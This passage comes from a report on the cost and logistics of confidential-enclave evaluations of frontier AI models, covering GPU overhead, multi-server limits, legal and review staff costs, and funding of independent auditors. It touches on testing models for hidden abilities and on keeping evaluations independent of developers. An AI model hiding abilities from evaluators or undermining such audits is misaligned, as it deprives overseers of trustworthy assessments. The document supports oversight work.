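Running the test five times to see how much the score varies would take about two and a half days and cost just under $1,000. If the slowdown in Tinfoil's comparison applied to this model, a single run with hooks to record activations would take more than two days and cost about $870. To save time and money, the evaluator could attach the hooks for only a few hundred of the questions.

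Tests of agents, which work through long tasks with tools such as a command line, need far more tokens. The model has to reread the earlier steps of the task as it goes, so most of the tokens are input. If an evaluator sets 100 tasks, lets the model try each one ten times, and needs two million tokens per attempt, the total is two billion tokens. At the input-heavy speed from SemiAnalysis, this would take about five days on the same server and cost $2,000. Overhead of 6.7% would add about $130.

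The overhead could be much higher if the evaluator ran one agent at a time. Confidential mode is least efficient with small batches, as the 63% measured by Schambach and colleagues shows. The evaluator would also be paying rent for GPUs that sat idle whenever the agent waited for a program to finish. Running many attempts at once helps with both problems, but each attempt needs its own sandbox so that the agents can't interfere with each other.

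Even so, an enclave needs far less computing than any other technical protection for a large model, because cryptographic proofs take many times as much GPU time as running the model.

### Models that need many machines

Nvidia's current confidential mode covers up to eight GPUs in one server. Eight B200s can hold well over a trillion weights at one byte each. Trask and colleagues note that frontier models are growing "beyond trillions of parameters", and the largest will need several servers.

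In an ordinary cluster, a server's network card can read GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, according to Asad and Grunseid. The data has to go from the first GPU over a slow encrypted link to its CPU, across the network to the second server's CPU, and over another slow encrypted link to the second GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting delay, but it could be large when a model constantly exchanges data between servers.

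A new standard, TDISP, would let an enclave include both the GPU and the network card so they could exchange data directly again, but the test system did not yet support it. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks would avoid the problem for many models by placing 72 GPUs in one protected system.

Encrypting the connections between GPUs in the same server adds less overhead. On four B200s, it reduced the data rate by 10–18% but made very small transfers take about four times as long. The effect on a test depends on how engineers divide the model among the GPUs. If the GPUs share the work of each layer, they have to combine their results every time they finish one. MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 3% of its speed when eight GPUs worked this way and 1.5% when four did. The four GPUs still delivered 94% as many tokens as the eight, so using four would nearly halve the rent per token as well as reduce the overhead.

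An evaluator who fine-tunes the model, for example to test for hidden abilities, should expect more overhead. Training on eight B200s took 11–13% longer in confidential mode, and 24% longer when it used 8-bit numbers for speed.

A model that fits into one server may still run too slowly there. Fixstars, which sells AI systems that customers run on their own premises, first found GLM-5.1 too slow to be practical on eight H200s. Its engineers had to make several changes, including moving part of the cache to the CPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid advise against that move in an enclave, because the cache would have to cross the encrypted link. Engineers may therefore have to tune a model again for confidential mode.

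Researchers who study a model's internals often use several machines. In tests of *vLLM-Lens*, GLM-5 ran across five machines and the trillion-weight Kimi-K2.5 across four. Pour Demain fitted GLM-5.1 into one server. Using several machines also creates a security problem, because the timing of messages between them could reveal how the model works. OpenMined listed this problem as unsolved after the 2024 trial.

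### Lawyers, reviewers and engineers

In the 2024 trial, people spent almost all of the 28 minutes agreeing on the code. Trask and colleagues still consider people the main bottleneck and name "legal agreements and code review" as the slowest parts. OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for their work on the 2026 pilot, but nobody has published how many hours that work took.

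A rough calculation shows how easily staff costs can exceed computing costs. Suppose two lawyers, two security reviewers and two engineers each spend two weeks on a first evaluation, at $100 an hour:

6 people × 80 hours × $100 = $48,000

This is nearly 250 times the computing budget for the 10,000 questions. The staff numbers are only illustrative, but even a tenth of this work would cost far more than the GPUs.

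Code review needs people who know enclaves well. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm Trail of Bits' review of a service that processes messages in enclaves with AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs. The firm found 28 problems, eight of which could have let an attacker bypass the privacy protection. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, needed outside specialists to find these problems despite having many engineers of its own. A small evaluator could hardly do such a review alone, but it could rely on a published audit of the shared software and check only what is new.

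Porting the developer's inference code to public functions may take longer still. This was too much work for the Gemini pilot, and larger models with more specialised software could need even more rewriting. The developer would also have to show that the rewritten model gives the same answers and runs fast enough, and its engineers would have to update the inspectable version whenever they changed the original software. A developer that expects many evaluations could spread this work across them, but it would probably refuse to do it for a single test. Sealing off the original code inside the enclave would take less work in that case.

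Failed runs also take up staff time, as they did in TrojAI, and an enclave makes errors even harder to find because neither side can freely inspect the other's files or read detailed error messages. Nvidia also disables some of its measuring tools in confidential mode because they could reveal protected data. Asad and Grunseid found that GPUs sometimes stayed in a bad state after a run. In one case, this made an overhead of 2% look like 16% until they restarted the machine. The two sides can find many errors beforehand with mock assets, but they should reserve time for at least one failed run with the real ones.

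Charnock and colleagues report that developers often give outside evaluators limited access, limited information and little time before a release. If an evaluator has two weeks and the legal work takes all of it, a fast enclave doesn't help. The developer and evaluator should therefore sign a general agreement and approve the common software well before a particular model is ready. Hurel and colleagues recommend standard names for levels of access, which would leave developers and evaluators less to negotiate.

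### Who pays

Renting the enclave is easily affordable for a test that costs $194, but whoever rents it can also switch it off. A developer that rented it could stop a run that seemed to be going badly. An evaluator that can afford the rent should therefore start the enclave itself, on a machine whose owner both sides accept.

The pilots relied heavily on grants and participants' staff time. OpenMined's work on secure evaluations has multi-year funding from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's executive director Miles Brundage said that his organisation "didn't take any compensation" for the Gemini evaluation. AVERI refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind. These credits help with ordinary tests but presumably don't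 cover the legal and engineering work an enclave needs.

Grants are better suited to a few pilots than to annual audits of every large developer. Brundage has suggested that the industry could pay into a common fund, or that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors. He cites financial auditing as a warning about evaluators coming to depend on the companies they examine. Under his second proposal, the companies that can best afford audits would pay for them but couldn't choose a lenient evaluator. Someone else, such as a regulator or an accreditation body, would have to choose. Under the Illinois law, however, large developers will hire their own auditors and so have a say in who examines them.

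Small evaluators would gain most from sharing the fixed costs. If the $48,000 in the example paid for standard contracts and reviewed software that 20 evaluations could use, each would cost $2,400 plus its own computing and any new review. The pilot facility that Pour Demain has proposed could host this shared work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that exist, and building the facility would help to close it. Without a shared facility, large institutes with their own lawyers and security engineers will probably carry out most confidential evaluations, and a small group with good questions may have to keep sending them through an API.
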